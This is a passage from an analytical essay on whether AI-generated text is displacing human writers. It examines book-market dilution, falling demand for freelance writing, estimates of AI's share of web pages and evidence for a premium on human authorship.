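Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the main harm to authors is dilution, in which so many cheap books enter the market that the average book earns less. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold. These are their most striking figures, but they are weak evidence of dilution because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it started almost empty. Even if authors had released books at a constant rate, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

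The comparison of launch periods avoids this problem. Among books with no detected AI text that had any sales, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre AI reached latest and least. If weaker authors adopted AI first, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, the remaining books should have looked stronger over time, which makes their decline more notable.

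This still isn't proof, because revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, and one exceptional genre doesn't rule out other causes. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that authors active before 2023 have published more since then, so human authors may have contributed to the crowding.

They conclude from that finding that AI has not displaced existing authors, which seems to contradict Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the two teams measured different things. An author can publish more books while earning less from each, and falling income per book gives an author a reason to publish more.

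American courts may have to decide whether AI text is replacing human writing in the market. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, Judge Chhabria wrote that market dilution could determine whether such training is legal, but found that the authors who sued had not supplied evidence of it.

### Which buyers knew

None of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether AI wrote any of it. Their sales are therefore strong evidence about $q$ and almost no evidence about $L$. Readers who bought a second book by the same author presumably liked the first, and someone who bought eight clearly accepts the text, but it is unknown whether they would accept AI authorship. The sales figures also don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where trying a book costs the reader nothing extra.

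The sales cast some doubt on the blind tests, in which readers mostly preferred short AI texts. AI-heavy books sold less and got lower star ratings, although few buyers can have known that AI had written much of the text. Suspicion of AI use can't explain much of this, because it was rare even in critical reviews. Part of the gap arose because AI-heavy books tended to have weaker authors, and the length of a novel probably explains some of the rest.

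Better evidence that people accept AI text comes from cases where the use of AI was open, such as the bot at Express.de. Reimers and Waldfogel mention Tim Boucher, who has written hundreds of books with AI and reports earning thousands of dollars from them, probably less than $100 a book. Businesses that generate their own copy are the clearest case, because they know AI wrote it and many have stopped paying someone else to write it.

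### Demand for freelance writers

AI's replacement of human writers shows up earliest in online freelance marketplaces, because clients buy one job at a time and can stop at any time. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a 30% fall for writing alone. It also describes a study that found much smaller losses for writing freelancers, with 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings. The gap may be partly due to measurement, since freelancers who already have clients don't necessarily lose work when new posts fall.

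How much AI replaces human writing depends heavily on the type of writing. University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes a study in which property descriptions and "about us" pages were among the worst-hit jobs. Both resemble the invented product description, since few people care who wrote them and a single page earns little.

The newest data comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Content writing made up 1.27% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2026, down about 31% from 1.84% a year earlier. Posts for content writing had already fallen more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. In the report's sample of ChatGPT conversations, 14.5% were about content writing.

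Chin and colleagues say there is no simple pattern of substitution, because 20 of the 63 kinds of work they compared didn't fit it. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may well be right for freelance work as a whole. But the paper's numbers for content writing look a lot like substitution. Even among AI-related posts, the share requesting AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025, perhaps because clients found they could write the prompts themselves.

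*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) finds similar evidence in spending records from Ramp, which manages business expenses. Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in late 2025. More than half of the firms that bought from these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from marketplace spending was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on AI.

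This covers every kind of freelance work, including programming and design. Stevens also chose firms that were buying from the marketplaces in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway, for example because they finished a project or hired someone permanently. The most reliant firms were already changing before ChatGPT appeared. So AI probably caused less of the fall than the raw numbers suggest.

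Some of the work has changed instead of disappearing. The remaining job posts in the study by Demirci and colleagues were more complex and better paid. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites the Guardian for an 87% rise in listings for cleaning up AI output, but freelancers complained that clients offered little for it. Clients may underestimate how much work it takes to repair a generated article.

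There is less sign of a sudden change among staff writers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that newspapers' job posts for writers and editors fell more gradually than their posts for other roles, with no abrupt collapse. American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, but Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, considers it extremely difficult to prove how many of those losses AI caused.

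None of these figures measures the second half of the definition, whether the audience stays. A client who generates an "about us" page has stopped paying a writer for it, but may never check whether customers noticed.

### AI's share of the web

Estimates of how much web text AI writes range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Source | What it counts | AI share |
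|---|---|---|
| Pew | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful estimate of the share of web pages that AI wrote or edited. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrects for human pages that detectors flag and AI pages that they miss. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

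The Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), used the same archive and one of the same detectors but reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages. Either difference could explain some of the gap between 10% and 24%. Language can't explain the gap, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others. Pew's 35% applies only to pages with a publication date, and Pew found one on 10–15% of pages.

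The 50% figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite checked 55,400 articles and lists, and that the share has barely moved since early 2025. The share is higher than for the web as a whole, which makes sense because articles that companies publish to attract search traffic are an obvious use for AI.

AI text can make up a large share of pages without making up a large share of what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites that other sites link to least, and on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia. Graphite found that people wrote 86% of Google's top-ranked articles, according to the newspaper To Vima.

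Not every AI page replaces a paid writer. The least-linked sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Most of these owners would probably have written their own page or done without, but some would have hired a writer, and that is the work that disappeared from the freelance marketplaces.

### A premium for human authorship

Cheap machine-made goods didn't eliminate handmade ones, and human writing might likewise survive as a separate, more expensive product. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) found in *The Handmade Effect* that people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to those described as machine-made, largely because handmade products seemed to contain love. People were more inclined to buy handmade gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients.

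If writing works the same way, buyers should pay extra for a human-written wedding poem or a novel bought as a gift, but not for a router manual. The comparison may not fully hold, because Granulo and colleagues traced the preference for human labour to the wish for something unique, not to love, and every copy of a novel is identical.

Book prices are weak evidence of a premium for human writing. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, human books cost $16.53 on average and AI books $7.93, but the human group includes textbooks and books from established publishers, which would cost more whoever wrote them. Shoppers also mostly couldn't tell which group a book was in, and people can't pay extra for human authorship they can't identify. The better evidence is still experimental, such as the bonus that Zhang and Gosline found for marketing copy.

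Literary fiction is the most likely place for a separate market because it already differs from the books AI competes with. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a novel's text was covered by rare phrases, defined as wording of at least five words that appears in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 42% of the text of the best-selling AI-heavy novels, 37% of the best-selling self-published novels without AI text, and 19% of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. Readers who want that kind of originality have less reason to see an AI thriller as a replacement, though the measure doesn't show that they would pay more for it.

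Amazon could test the premium on human writing by showing some shoppers the AI declarations it collects from authors and comparing their purchases with other shoppers' purchases. The result would depend on authors telling the truth, but it would be the first large measurement of what readers buy when they know whether a book contains AI-generated text.
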